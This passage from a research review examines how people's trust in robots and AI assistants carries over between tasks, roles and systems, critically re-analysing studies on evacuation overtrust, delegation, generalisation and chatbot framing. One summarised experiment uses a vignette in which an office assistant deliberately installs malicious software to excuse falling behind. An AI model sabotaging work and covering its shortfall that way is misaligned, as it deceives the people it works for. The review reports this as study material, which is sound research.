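| Robot made mistakes | 29 | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3 |

The groups did not differ significantly in either average or in the number of tasks people gave the robot. But for fixing broken equipment, both spaceship groups trusted the robot more than the control group did. Law and colleagues suggest that these participants knew the robot had a welder, which is not obvious when it is standing still. Repairing equipment was also the warehouse task most like what they had seen, which fits Soh and colleagues' finding that trust carries over between similar tasks. An average over ten mostly different tasks would hide this effect.

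The faults were a weak test of whether distrust carries over. In the tutorial, the robot named the wrong destination, said a damaged tube was undamaged, got its welder stuck for about three seconds and announced a repair it had already finished. It then worked normally for the whole mission, so by the time these participants reached the warehouse, they had mostly seen a robot that worked. The groups were also small. With about 25 people in each, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.8 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a moderate amount of carry-over.

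In a third study, 52 people watched videos of the robot doing warehouse tasks. After each video, they rated their trust in it for a different task, and at the end they rated how similar the tasks in each pair were. Across all participants, similarity did not predict trust. When the researchers looked at each person's four pairs of ratings separately, 12 people trusted the robot more when the tasks were more similar, 23 trusted it less and 17 showed no relationship. Law and colleagues concluded that trust transfer is "solely dependent on the individual's background and judgment".

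Four pairs of ratings per person are far too few to support this. If similarity and trust were unrelated and both followed bell curves, a correlation from four pairs would be equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. About a third of the 52 people would have a correlation above 0.33, a third below −0.33 and a third in between, or about 17 in each group. The actual split of 12, 23 and 17 is not very different. Even if everyone had a true correlation of 0.5, about one person in five would show a negative one by chance. To find out whether people really differ, the researchers would have to retest them and see whether the same people showed the same pattern.

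The lack of an overall relationship is evidence against a strong link between similarity and trust. But the study did not measure trust in the unseen tasks before people watched the videos, so it could not separate the effect of a video from their existing views. Someone might trust a robot to stack boxes but not to talk to delivery people, whatever they had just watched it do.

Law and colleagues also considered the explanation that people may assume whoever put a robot in a warehouse chose one suited to the work. By the same reasoning, if a company offers its assistant as a carer, the son may take that as evidence that it can do the job, and give little weight to the calendar record, whether it is good or bad.

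### Aims, and the agent behind the machine

People also form a view of a robot's intentions, which can carry over separately from their view of its ability. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, had 400 people play an online game with a simulated drone. In each round, they could let the drone choose where to fly or give up points to steer it themselves. Each person's drone either coped well with bad weather or did not, and either took risks to reach more targets or played safe.

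After five rounds of searching for targets, the players moved on to mapping, which required the same ability to work in bad weather but not the same choice between risks, and fire-fighting, which involved that choice but required a different ability. Half the players believed that another person was steering the drone. The other half believed it was a robot, and Xie and colleagues tested carry-over in this half. On a scale from 0 to 1, these players' ratings of the robot's ability differed from their searching ratings by 0.14 for mapping and 0.17 for fire-fighting. Their ratings of its appetite for risk differed by 0.22 for mapping and 0.16 for fire-fighting. Each judgement therefore carried over more to the task where it was relevant.

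The differences are small, and two close ratings do not prove that trust carried over, since someone who answers 0.5 to every question will give matching ratings whether or not it did. But that habit would not make ability ratings closer for one task and risk ratings closer for the other.

Players also handed over control more often when they judged the drone capable and its attitude to risk similar to their own. Their stated trust alone predicted their decisions less well. In the household, a son who has noticed that the assistant always books the earlier train in case of delays may expect it to be quick to ring a doctor as well. He would be carrying over a judgement about its caution, which is not quite the same as good will. A drone might share a player's dislike of risk without caring whether the player wins.

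Whether people think they are dealing with the same agent also seems to matter a little. In *Multi-device trust transfer*, Okuoka, Enami and colleagues (2022) showed 600 people an animation of a self-driving car parking successfully. They asked about trust in a second machine, either a self-driving truck or a delivery drone, before and after the animation. Trust rose by about the same amount for the truck and the drone. Some of the rise may have come from answering the same questions twice, since no group answered them without watching the car succeed.

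The comparison between agents avoids this problem. Some participants saw an animated character leave the car and take control of the second machine, while others saw a different character, with its own name and voice, in each machine. General trust in the second machine rose more when the same character moved to it. The design somewhat resembles the smart home study, in which students heard either one voice or four, but here the machine changed too.

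Trust also rose when the characters were different, so at least some of the increase may have been spillover between systems. The type of agent accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in the change in general trust, and it did not reliably affect whether people expected the second machine to succeed at its task. A company that moves a familiar voice from the calendar to a bedside device might therefore make the family feel slightly better about the device without making them more confident that it can detect a fall.

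### From escort to emergency guide

The experiment closest to a change of role is Robinette, Li and colleagues' *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). A robot led each participant through an office building to a meeting room. It took some straight there and led others into the wrong room first, where it circled before continuing. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When participants opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in through.

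All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it guide badly a few minutes earlier. The researchers also tested other failures on smaller numbers of people. *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016) describes trials in which the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. In other trials, the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture during the emergency, and some people still did as it directed. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) reports that, in total, 27 of 29 people followed the robot or stayed beside it after a failure.

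The same research group had found the opposite in computer simulations. After a robot guided people badly through a simulated maze, the share who chose to follow it in a second round, which simulated an emergency, fell by about half. People also lost trust in a simulated robot that took a roundabout route to a meeting room before an emergency. People who are calm at a keyboard may respond differently in a smoke-filled corridor. In a later review, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) argues that people in an emergency tend to react to a robot without considering how well it has performed.

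Half the participants had little reason to trust the robot as an escort and followed it anyway, so the result does not show that trust carries over from one role to another. Their behaviour suggests that distrust did not carry over, but even that is uncertain because only 13 people saw the bad guidance. If one person in five would refuse to follow the robot after seeing its mistakes, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that all 13 would follow it.

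Participants who followed the robot were also relying on it, but they may not have trusted it. Wagner and colleagues report that many participants did not notice the exit sign, so they may not have realised that they had a choice. Some did not feel in danger or assumed that the smoke was part of an experiment. Most said afterwards that following the robot meant they trusted it, but they may have inferred this from having followed it. Wagner and colleagues also describe a study in which a robot asked to be let into a locked student residence. Of the 15 people who thought it might be carrying a bomb, 13 let it in.

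Alternatively, the robot's role itself may have produced the reliance. The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and during the alarm it lit up and pointed with white arms. The researchers suggested that it had become an authority figure. Participants may have trusted its label, as they would a firefighter's uniform, despite having seen it make mistakes. Researchers could test this by labelling the robot as an office messenger for half the participants while keeping its mistakes the same.

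Other cues about who knows the way out also affect whether people follow a robot. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that people in a simulated emergency were more likely to follow a robot against the crowd if it explained itself. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) found that most people in another simulation followed the crowd when it ran towards a different exit from the robot's. Participants in the office building had no crowd to follow.

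The change of role in that building was only partial. The stakes and the robot's authority changed when the alarm went off, but it carried the same label throughout, and its job was still to guide people. Its earlier mistakes were therefore unusually relevant, since a robot that cannot find a meeting room may well be unable to find an exit. An assistant that makes scheduling errors, by contrast, might still know when to call an ambulance.

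The result is most worrying for the mother, who may have to decide quickly and alone. If the assistant wakes her at night and tells her to leave by the back door, she may obey it, even though she would have questioned what it told her about a hair appointment.

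## Experiments with AI software that does several tasks

A chatbot user can switch tasks by typing a different request, and the screen looks the same even if the system is much worse at the new task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju measured what people expected of one such assistant as they moved between three tasks. The AI was an assistant throughout, so the experiment concerns carry-over between tasks, not between social roles.

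### One assistant and three tasks

The 240 participants, all American adults, worked through ten questions in each of three tasks. They judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures. The researchers put the tasks in random order. They had scripted the assistant's answers so that it was right 30 per cent of the time in grammar, 60 per cent in travel planning and 90 per cent in the picture questions. On each question, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and the assistant's answer, and estimated how likely the assistant was to get the next question right. This produced 7,200 decisions.

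A person's prior belief is their estimate before seeing any answers in a task, and their posterior belief is their estimate after the last answer. People whose posterior was 10 points higher in one task had a prior about 3 points higher in the next. The coefficient was 0.296 in a mixed-effects model, which partly adjusts for some people being generally more optimistic than others, and 0.432 in a simpler regression without this adjustment.

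The researchers took zero as the rational benchmark, reasoning that the tasks were unrelated. But by the formula for how much a record in one role should count, a coefficient of 0.3 is exactly right if the spreads are equal and the correlation between the tasks is 0.3. Participants could not have known that the researchers had fixed each score separately. If a real assistant misjudged seven sentences out of ten, that would be some reason to doubt its itineraries too. In a yes-or-no task, 30 per cent is also worse than chance, and participants may have taken it as a sign that something was badly wrong with the whole assistant. An experiment with one scripted assistant cannot show how closely these tasks are related in real ones, or therefore whether people carried over too much from one task to another.

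### Optimism or experience

The coefficient may also partly measure a stable optimism about AI that some people bring to every task. The researchers ran several models relevant to this possibility, and the results differ widely.

| Model | Predictor of the prior in the next task | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-effects | Posterior in the previous task | 0.296 | 0.043 |
| Ordinary regression | Posterior in the previous task | 0.432 | 0.045 |
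| Ordinary regression with both predictors | Posterior in the previous task | 0.425 | 0.046 |
| | Assistant's actual accuracy in the previous task | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Each person compared only with themselves | Posterior in the previous task | 0.041 | 0.050 |
| Mixed-effects | Assistant's actual accuracy in the previous task | 0.088 | 0.023 |

The main mixed-effects model only partly controls for optimism, because it treats a person's general outlook as unrelated to their posterior in the previous task, where an optimist would probably have given high estimates too. Adding measures of AI literacy and enjoyment of hard thinking left the coefficient at 0.297. The researchers did not add readiness to trust automation, although they had found that it was associated with much higher priors.

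Comparing each person only with themselves removes stable optimism, and the coefficient then falls to 0.041, which is not significantly different from zero. This probably understates carry-over, because each person changed task only twice. Someone who happens to begin the second task with an unusually high estimate will tend to end it with a high one, then begin the third nearer their usual level. Their posterior has then gone up while their prior has gone down, which lowers the coefficient.

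The random order of the tasks allows a cleaner test, since chance decided whether a person had just seen the assistant do well or badly. The researchers report both a nonsignificant and a significant effect of the assistant's actual accuracy on the next prior. An ordinary regression gave a nonsignificant coefficient of 0.018. It included the person's posterior as well as accuracy, although the researchers write that accuracy replaced the posterior. A mixed-effects model that included accuracy but not the posterior gave a significant coefficient of 0.088.

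The model without the posterior is better for testing whether experience carries over. The assistant's accuracy affects the next prior mainly by changing what people think of the assistant, which is what the posterior measures. Holding the posterior fixed therefore removes most of the effect that the test is meant to detect.

On this estimate, having just used an assistant that was right 90 per cent of the time, rather than 30 per cent, raised the next prior by about 5 points out of 100. The published coefficients imply that posteriors were about 33 points higher after the picture questions than after grammar. By a rough calculation, each 10 points of belief that came from experience would then have carried over as about 1.6 points, roughly half the main model's estimate. Stable optimism may account for much of the difference.

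Randomizing the order of the tasks still leaves some doubt. Each level of accuracy was used in only one task, so some of the apparent effect of accuracy could come from having just looked at pictures instead of sentences. Also, everyone who started a third task had already done the other two, in one order or the other. If people form an impression from everything they have seen, comparing them only by their most recent task will miss part of the carry-over.

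### Slow learning in the new task

Participants also revised their beliefs slowly within each task. Before it began, they said what they would think of the assistant if its next answer were right, and what they would think if it were wrong. From this the researchers worked out how firmly each person held their prior, which they expressed as a number of imaginary earlier answers. Bayes' rule then gives the change in belief after each real answer:

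change = (outcome − current belief) / (imaginary answers + real answers so far)

The outcome is 100 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Participants' beliefs moved in the direction this rule gives, but only 52% as far.

Suppose the son expects the assistant to be right about medicines 80 per cent of the time because it has been good with the calendar, and he holds this belief as firmly as if he had seen nine answers. The assistant then gets three out of ten questions about medicines right. Bayes' rule would lower his estimate to about 54 per cent, but if he revised it by only half as much, it would fall to about 67 per cent. Even a small amount of misplaced trust could therefore persist for some time after evidence against it appears.

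People may not be quite as slow as this suggests. Many probably answered the hypothetical questions carelessly, and random error in the benchmark makes the measured rate lower than the true one. Only 3,430 belief changes passed the strictest quality checks, though looser checks gave similar rates of 0.47 to 0.49. Participants also saw the correct answer every time, which the son would not.

People were more likely to let the assistant answer a question when they thought it was accurate, and less likely when they felt sure of themselves. With both taken into account, believing the assistant to be 10 points more accurate was associated with about 21 per cent higher odds of letting it answer, and self-confidence 10 points higher with about 14 per cent lower odds. On these figures, the 5 points of belief that people carried over from a very good assistant rather than a very bad one would raise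 a 50 per cent chance of handing over the next question to only 52 or 53 per cent. Participants had only a bonus of up to £3 at stake.

### From one language to another

In *Mind the Gap!*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) observed reliance more directly, using a real language model. Bilingual participants wrote two advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund, one in English and one in Spanish, with an AI writing assistant that was likely to be weaker in Spanish. People who had started in Spanish used the English assistant less than people who had started in English. There was also moderate evidence that people who had started in English used the Spanish assistant more than people who had started in Spanish. Fatigue alone would not explain both results, because it should have reduced use of the assistant for the second advertisement in either language. The change in use did not affect how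 effective the advertisements were at raising money.

The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), whose design was close to ideal for measuring carry-over. People delegated two independent prediction tasks to an AI. For some, the AI gave the best possible predictions in both tasks, while for others it made a systematic error in one. The error reduced trust and delegation in the other task as well.

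Biswas and colleagues regard such results as violations of choice independence, an axiom of expected utility theory. Roughly, it holds that someone who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it after the same third gamble is mixed into both. But the axiom concerns gambles whose odds are known. Someone who doesn't know how good an assistant is in English, and learns that it is poor in Spanish, can treat that as evidence without violating the axiom. The charge of irrationality is stronger in the experiment with prediction tasks, where the two tasks were independent, though it still depends on whether participants had good reason to know this.

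People may also have to judge an AI on one task by how it does on another. In an experiment by Pareek and colleagues, which *Mind the Gap!* also summarises, people classified familiar and unfamiliar items with an AI's help. How much they trusted the AI on the unfamiliar items depended on how it had done on the familiar ones. The son is in this position when he asks about his mother's tablets, since he can recognise a wrong dentist appointment but not a wrong answer about a drug interaction.

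### What people conclude from a single answer

Users often judge an assistant by one striking answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people who have seen a language model answer one question judge its chance of getting another right. They call this the "human generalization function". Participants first estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of AI, ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles.

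For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and sampled those pairs more heavily until they had 18,972 examples. The model predicted that a wrong answer would change a person's belief about another question 46 per cent of the time, and a right answer 32 per cent of the time. For example, a mistake in chemistry would probably affect people's expectations about metabolism questions, but a correct answer about a television sitcom would not affect their expectations about arithmetic.

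This asymmetry is the reverse of the one Reeder and Brewer proposed for how people judge each other's competence, in which one success counts for more than one failure. The difference may arise because people expect an AI to get most questions right, so they would learn more from a mistake than from a correct answer. The predictions for easy questions also fit this explanation. Getting a basic question about colour right would do little to convince people that a model could handle complex chemistry, but getting it wrong would raise doubts.

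*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) seems to conflict with this, because its participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. But the two findings are compatible. A single answer is weak evidence, so a person may ignore it when judging the AI on a very different subject and still believe that an AI that is good at one thing will be good at most things. A year of faultless appointments is much stronger evidence, and might affect expectations even about very different subjects.

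Vafa and colleagues show how a more capable model can give worse results in use because people generalise from what they have seen it do. They imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at simpler single-variable calculus. A user who tries the first may correctly decide to use it only for arithmetic. A user who tries the second may conclude that it can do all mathematics, and then rely on its wrong answers to single-variable calculus problems.

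They also tested eight real models against people's predicted expectations, and varied how sure a person would have to be before relying on an answer. When 50 per cent was enough, GPT-4 matched expectations best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When people needed to be 99 per cent sure, as they might for medicines, it came last with 0.379, while a much smaller model called Alpaca scored 0.392. The researchers concluded that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences. That is a lot to conclude from a gap of 0.013, 500 sampled pairs of questions, and models that are now several generations old. The low scores of all eight models are more worrying. At the strictest setting, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong, and 0.379 means people would have given GPT-4 about a 62 per cent chance of getting those questions right.

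### Judging AI by what humans find hard

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest why some answers change people's minds more than others. People assume that what is hard for a human is hard for an AI, which they call human projection. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of the chatbot, and to a sample of people. ChatGPT got 82 per cent right and the people 67 per cent, but the number of people who failed a problem did not predict whether ChatGPT would fail it.

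The 911 participants who then predicted ChatGPT's performance did not anticipate this. They gave it about a 90 per cent chance on the problems that people found easiest and 65 per cent on the hardest. After seeing ChatGPT's answer to one problem, they revised their estimate for another by an amount that depended on the first problem's difficulty. According to the published estimates, a success on one of the hardest problems raised expectations about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. Failing an easy problem lowered expectations about 5 points more than failing a hard one.

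A careful ten-year-old would avoid double-booking a dentist appointment. If the family judges how hard a task is for the assistant by how hard it is for people, the mistake will lower their trust in its medical advice more than it should.

People can keep projecting in this way even when they have a record for each kind of task. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or an AI. The AI was right 66 per cent of the time on both kinds of problem. The human was right 78 per cent of the time on problems labelled blue, which people find easy, and 23 per cent of the time on green problems, which people find hard. The best policy was therefore to use the human for blue and the AI for green. When the AI had a name and answered as if it were typing, 34 per cent of participants ended up choosing it for both colours and 55 per cent chose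 the best policy. When the researchers presented it as a black box, the figures were 15 per cent and 73 per cent.

Most people therefore learned to treat the two kinds of problem differently. Those who did not may have lacked evidence, because participants saw only the result of the option they picked. Someone who soon settled on the AI for every problem would never have found out that the human was better at the blue ones. A family that lets its assistant handle everything likewise has no chance to compare it with a person on each kind of task.

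Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that gives advice to parents. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its real failures. Some parents saw reasonable failures, which missed the point in an understandable way, while others saw equally useless answers that no sensible person would have given. If a parent asked which car seat to buy, for example, an answer about where to fit the seat would be a reasonable failure, while one about brands of baby food would be unreasonable. The unreasonable answers reduced trust 75 per cent more. When offered a link to either the chatbot or parenting articles, 49 per cent of those who had seen reasonable failures chose the chatbot, compared with 39 per cent of the others. Only 3.3 per cent of the first group and 1.3 per cent of the second went on to use it.

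These parents may have been right to conclude that Dewey did not understand questions as a person would, but absurd answers are also the easiest to catch. If the son asks about his mother's blood pressure tablets and gets a paragraph about baby food, he will ignore it. An answer about the right tablets with the wrong dose is more dangerous, because he might not notice the error, and even if he did, it would look like an understandable mistake.

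More recent evidence on difficulty is mixed. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed at one, three or five of them, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. More failures led to lower bids, which averaged 27, 24 and 21 cents. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference in the expected direction but not significant.

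The experiment could easily have missed a small effect, because Anthis and colleagues had planned its size to detect a difference of about 5 cents. On a questionnaire, failures on simple diagrams did reduce people's expectations of AI significantly more. Participants also had less need to rely on intuitions about difficulty, because the failures followed an obvious pattern and, before bidding, everyone saw a summary of how often the tool had failed. The participants who predicted ChatGPT's mathematics had seen only one answer.

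### When a different AI fails

A family can also lose trust in its assistant because of something another company's AI did. This is spillover between systems. The best-known evidence for it comes from Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), who studied failures in government welfare programmes. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, summarise the work as 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people. After an AI made a wrong decision, participants thought worse of other AI systems with similar responsibilities. They generalised less from a human official's wrong decision to other officials. Longoni and colleagues attribute this difference to people seeing algorithms as more alike than humans are.

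Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, looked for the same effect between algorithms with unrelated jobs. According to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, people who had seen one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use the others. Richardson and colleagues suggest that the failure lowers people's confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together. If so, the effect would be a change of attitude towards AI in general.

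Manoli and colleagues studied moral judgement, which is closer to trust in integrity than in ability. In their first experiment, about 720 people read about an office assistant that either installed software as normal or deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. The assistant was described as a chatbot to some participants and as a person to others. Participants then rated how likely such assistants in general were to act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating for chatbots was 2.74 after the normal act and 3.93 after the malicious one. For human assistants, the averages were 2.67 and 3.49. The two increases did not differ significantly, so this experiment did not reproduce Longoni and colleagues' finding that people generalise more from AI than from people.

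The second experiment did find a difference. The 684 participants read about an assistant called Ezal, either human or artificial, and rated AIs in general and humans in general. An immoral act by the artificial Ezal raised the rating for AIs from 2.51 to 3.61, while the same act by the human Ezal barely changed the rating for humans, from 4.05 to 4.15.

Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but even after reading about Ezal's sabotage, participants thought AIs in general less likely to behave immorally than humans in general. Participants had also met thousands of people, so they could learn very little about humanity from one more bad example, but might reasonably learn more about AI from a single story. Some spillover may also be technically justified, because two companies' products can run on the same underlying model.

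Spillover seems to be weaker when people can see who made the mistake. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine a technician scanning them for a blood clot. In some versions, the technician made an error and an AI helped to correct it. They analysed the results together with those of 157 people from a study of academic advising, *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), which measured trust in the adviser, the AI and the pair separately. In both settings, errors reduced trust in the human expert but had no clear effect on trust in the AI or the team. The expert and the AI were easy to judge separately, since one was human and the AI had made no mistakes.

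A general-purpose assistant makes it much harder to assign blame, because a family hears the same voice apologise whether the fault was in the speech recognition, the language model or a dentist's website.

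## Experiments that change the role an AI plays

Most of the experiments described so far kept the AI in one role and changed its task or accuracy. Other researchers have kept the information the same and changed who seems to be giving it. For example, the same advice about a vaccine can read like a tip from a colleague or an instruction from a government office. These experiments show whether a role by itself affects trust, but most cannot show whether trust carries over between roles, because the participants had no earlier experience of the AI in a different role.

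### The same advice from a colleague or an official

In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) worked with 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. These women advise households on matters such as vaccination and childbirth. They had done the job for almost 15 years on average, and none had used a chatbot built on a large language model.

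The researchers made mock-ups of four WhatsApp chatbots that presented the same guidance in different ways. On the BCG vaccine, which protects against tuberculosis, all four advised giving it at birth or, failing that, within the first year. The neutral version gave only this advice. The peer-statistics version added that 84 per cent of health workers in the area did the same. The peer-story version attributed the advice to Radhika, a nearby health worker, and the authority version cited Health Department guidelines and displayed the department's emblem.

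Each worker saw the four versions in two pairs and chose the one she preferred from each. The peer-story version won 53 of its 61 comparisons, the peer-statistics version 36, the neutral version 22 and the authority version 11. In interviews, the workers said they usually take their questions to a colleague first. One recalled that a supervisor had scolded her in front of 15 others for entering 1,000 vials of vaccine instead of 100. After that she stopped asking about her mistakes, and she thought she would learn faster from a chatbot that told her about colleagues who had made similar ones.

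The workers then read four exchanges with the chatbots and decided whether they would follow the advice. Two exchanges were about clear cases, where the official protocol settles the answer. The other two were about ambiguous cases, where the protocol was hard to carry out, such as when a mother wants to give birth in a hospital or clinic but her family refuses. About half of the advice was wrong. The last column of the table gives the researchers' measure of calibrated trust, which is the percentage of correct advice that workers would follow minus the percentage of wrong advice they would follow.

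| Version | Case | Would follow correct advice | Would follow wrong advice | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Clear | 81.8% | 55.6% | 26.3 |
| | Ambiguous | 85.7% | 53.3% | 32.4 |
| Peer statistics | Clear | 86.7% | 57.1% | 29.5 |
| | Ambiguous | 71.4% | 80.0% | −8.6 |
| Peer story | Clear | 75.0% | 90.0% | −15.0 |
| | Ambiguous | 93.8% | 100.0% | −6.2 |
| Authority | Clear | 90.5% | 9.1% | 81.4 |
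| | Ambiguous | 88.9% | 7.1% | 81.8 |

Workers therefore accepted the most wrong advice from the version they liked most, and very little from the one they liked least. Each percentage rests on only 11 to 21 answers, but the contrast is too large to be chance. With clear and ambiguous cases combined, the percentages imply that workers would have followed 34 of 36 pieces of wrong advice from the peer-story version and two of 25 from the authority version. The apparent source made much less difference to whether they accepted correct advice, with figures of 24 of 28 and 35 of 39.

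Wadhwa and colleagues also conclude that ambiguity made these effects stronger, but the numbers hardly support this. Acceptance of wrong advice went from 18 of 20 in unambiguous cases to 16 of 16 in ambiguous ones for the peer-story version, and from one of 11 to one of 14 for the authority version. The paper also prints the same regression coefficients for both kinds of case, so the table is probably more reliable. The table's negative figures don't mean that workers preferred wrong advice, since differences of that size could easily arise by chance in such small groups.

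One worker said that when the peer-story version confirmed something she did every day, she "didn't stop to think." Another read that a child who misses the measles and rubella vaccine at nine months should not have it later. She had never heard this, but the chatbot attributed it to a colleague at her own health centre, so she assumed the guidance had changed. A third noticed an error in the authority version because its official style made her slow down and compare the answer with what she knew.

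Another possible explanation is that the versions made slightly different claims. In the authority version, the wrong advice about the reluctant family was that official guidelines tell workers not to insist. A worker trained on those guidelines could recognise this as false. In the peer-story version, a colleague had stopped trying to persuade the family, which could easily have happened. The official voice may therefore have helped because these workers knew what the real officials recommend. The son who asks about his mother's tablets doesn't know what officials recommend, and an official tone might only make him more likely to believe a wrong answer.

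Wadhwa and colleagues consider the workers' trust in peers reasonable, because peers often know better than the protocol what a family will accept, and following them usually works. The problem is that the chatbot benefited from this trust even though no peer could answer for its advice. This differs from carry-over as defined here, because the workers had formed their trust by dealing with people, not with the same chatbot in another role. The workers also read single exchanges and had no patient to treat. After months of use, an official tone might become routine and no longer make them pause.

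### Labels and areas of life

A label can affect how people judge identical content even when it names no human source. In an experiment published in 1996, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and Glenn Leshner showed people the same news and entertainment programmes on television sets. People rated the programmes more highly when they watched them on separate sets labelled for news and entertainment than on a single set labelled for both. If the same holds for AI, people may rate medical advice from a general-purpose assistant lower than identical advice from a chatbot that gives only medical advice.

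A limited search of recent preprints found no experiment that described the same chatbot as a specialist to some people and a generalist to others. A fairly similar study by Mao and colleagues displayed either one function or three and found no reliable effect on trust.

*Watching AI Think* (2026) tested an expert style of reasoning rather than an expert label. Participants discussed personal problems with chatbots that displayed their reasoning, one of them in the style of an expert. Many found the expert-style chatbot competent and logical, and some were willing to follow its suggestions for that reason. Others felt dismissed and thought it lacked empathy, particularly when the problem concerned their feelings, and some of them were less willing to follow its suggestions. An expert style may therefore help when an AI acts as an adviser but hurt when it acts as a companion.

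People also trust AI to different degrees in different areas of life before they know anything about a particular system. In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) had each of 280 Italians read a history of AI, a description of its technical abilities, or a recipe for tiramisu. Participants then imagined using an AI in insurance, medicine and personal relationships, once to get a recommendation and once to generate something.

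The texts about AI did not raise trust significantly above the level in the tiramisu group. The area of life mattered far more, with trust highest in insurance, somewhat lower in medicine but still above the midpoint of the scale, and below the midpoint in relationships. Participants trusted recommendations more than generated content in insurance and relationships, but not in medicine, where the generated content was a diet plan and so resembled a recommendation. Guidi and colleagues used only one scenario for each combination, so some of these differences may come from the particular scenarios.

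These results make it harder to interpret a fall in trust when an assistant changes role. Suppose a family trusts its assistant less with a quarrel between siblings than with the home insurance. The assistant's good record with the insurance may still have carried over, because the family might have trusted it even less with the quarrel if it had handled the insurance badly.

### Whether warmth makes an AI seem competent

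People who enjoy an assistant's company may also come to see it as knowledgeable. In McAllister's terms, affective trust would raise cognitive trust. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, attribute this to the halo effect, in which people who notice one good quality, such as politeness, assume others, such as accuracy. Their argument includes no new data, and recent experiments support it only inconsistently.

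Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had a photo of a man or a picture of a computer, the name David or a code number, and a friendly or machine-like writing style. People who found it more humanlike tended to trust it more, with correlations of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust. The two kinds of trust correlated at 0.45. However, none of the design features had a significant effect on either kind of trust.

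This result is weak evidence against a halo effect because the experiment could hardly have detected one. On a seven-point scale, people rated the most humanlike design only 0.57 points more humanlike than the most machine-like one. Even if the whole correlation were causal, that difference would raise cognitive trust by about 0.12 points, which an experiment with groups of roughly 157 people could easily miss. The correlation may exist only because people who like chatbots rate them highly on everything.

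Warmth had a clearer effect when it was more obvious. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. For some people, the chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and emotional words. When the chatbot was wrong, its warmth roughly doubled the odds that a person would choose its answer. Warmth did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers. Each question had three wrong options, so some people may have exchanged one wrong answer for another.

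Warmth may have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, rather than making its mistakes harder to notice. The estimated effect on agreement was almost as large when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, though the effect for right answers and the effect across all answers both narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth also had no clear effect on whether people checked the answers elsewhere. Checking depended much more on the person, with 82 people consulting ordinary websites for every question and 63 never doing so. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check.

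The same researchers found nearly the opposite in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), which asked 407 people to decide on the budget for an invented city's flood barrier. Participants read an expert recommendation and then talked to an assistant that argued against it. The assistant was either warm or neutral, and it related its arguments to some participants' jobs and hobbies but not others'. The neutral assistant that made no personal references reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only personal references weakened this effect by about 7 points out of 100, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as one with neither.

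Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional trust or on trust in the assistant's competence, and it did not change decisions. In every version, between 54 and 60 per cent of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. When the researchers accounted for both kinds of trust, people with more trust in the assistant's competence had moved further from the experts, while people with more emotional trust had moved less. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that affection makes people accept advice, although participants rated their trust only after deciding.

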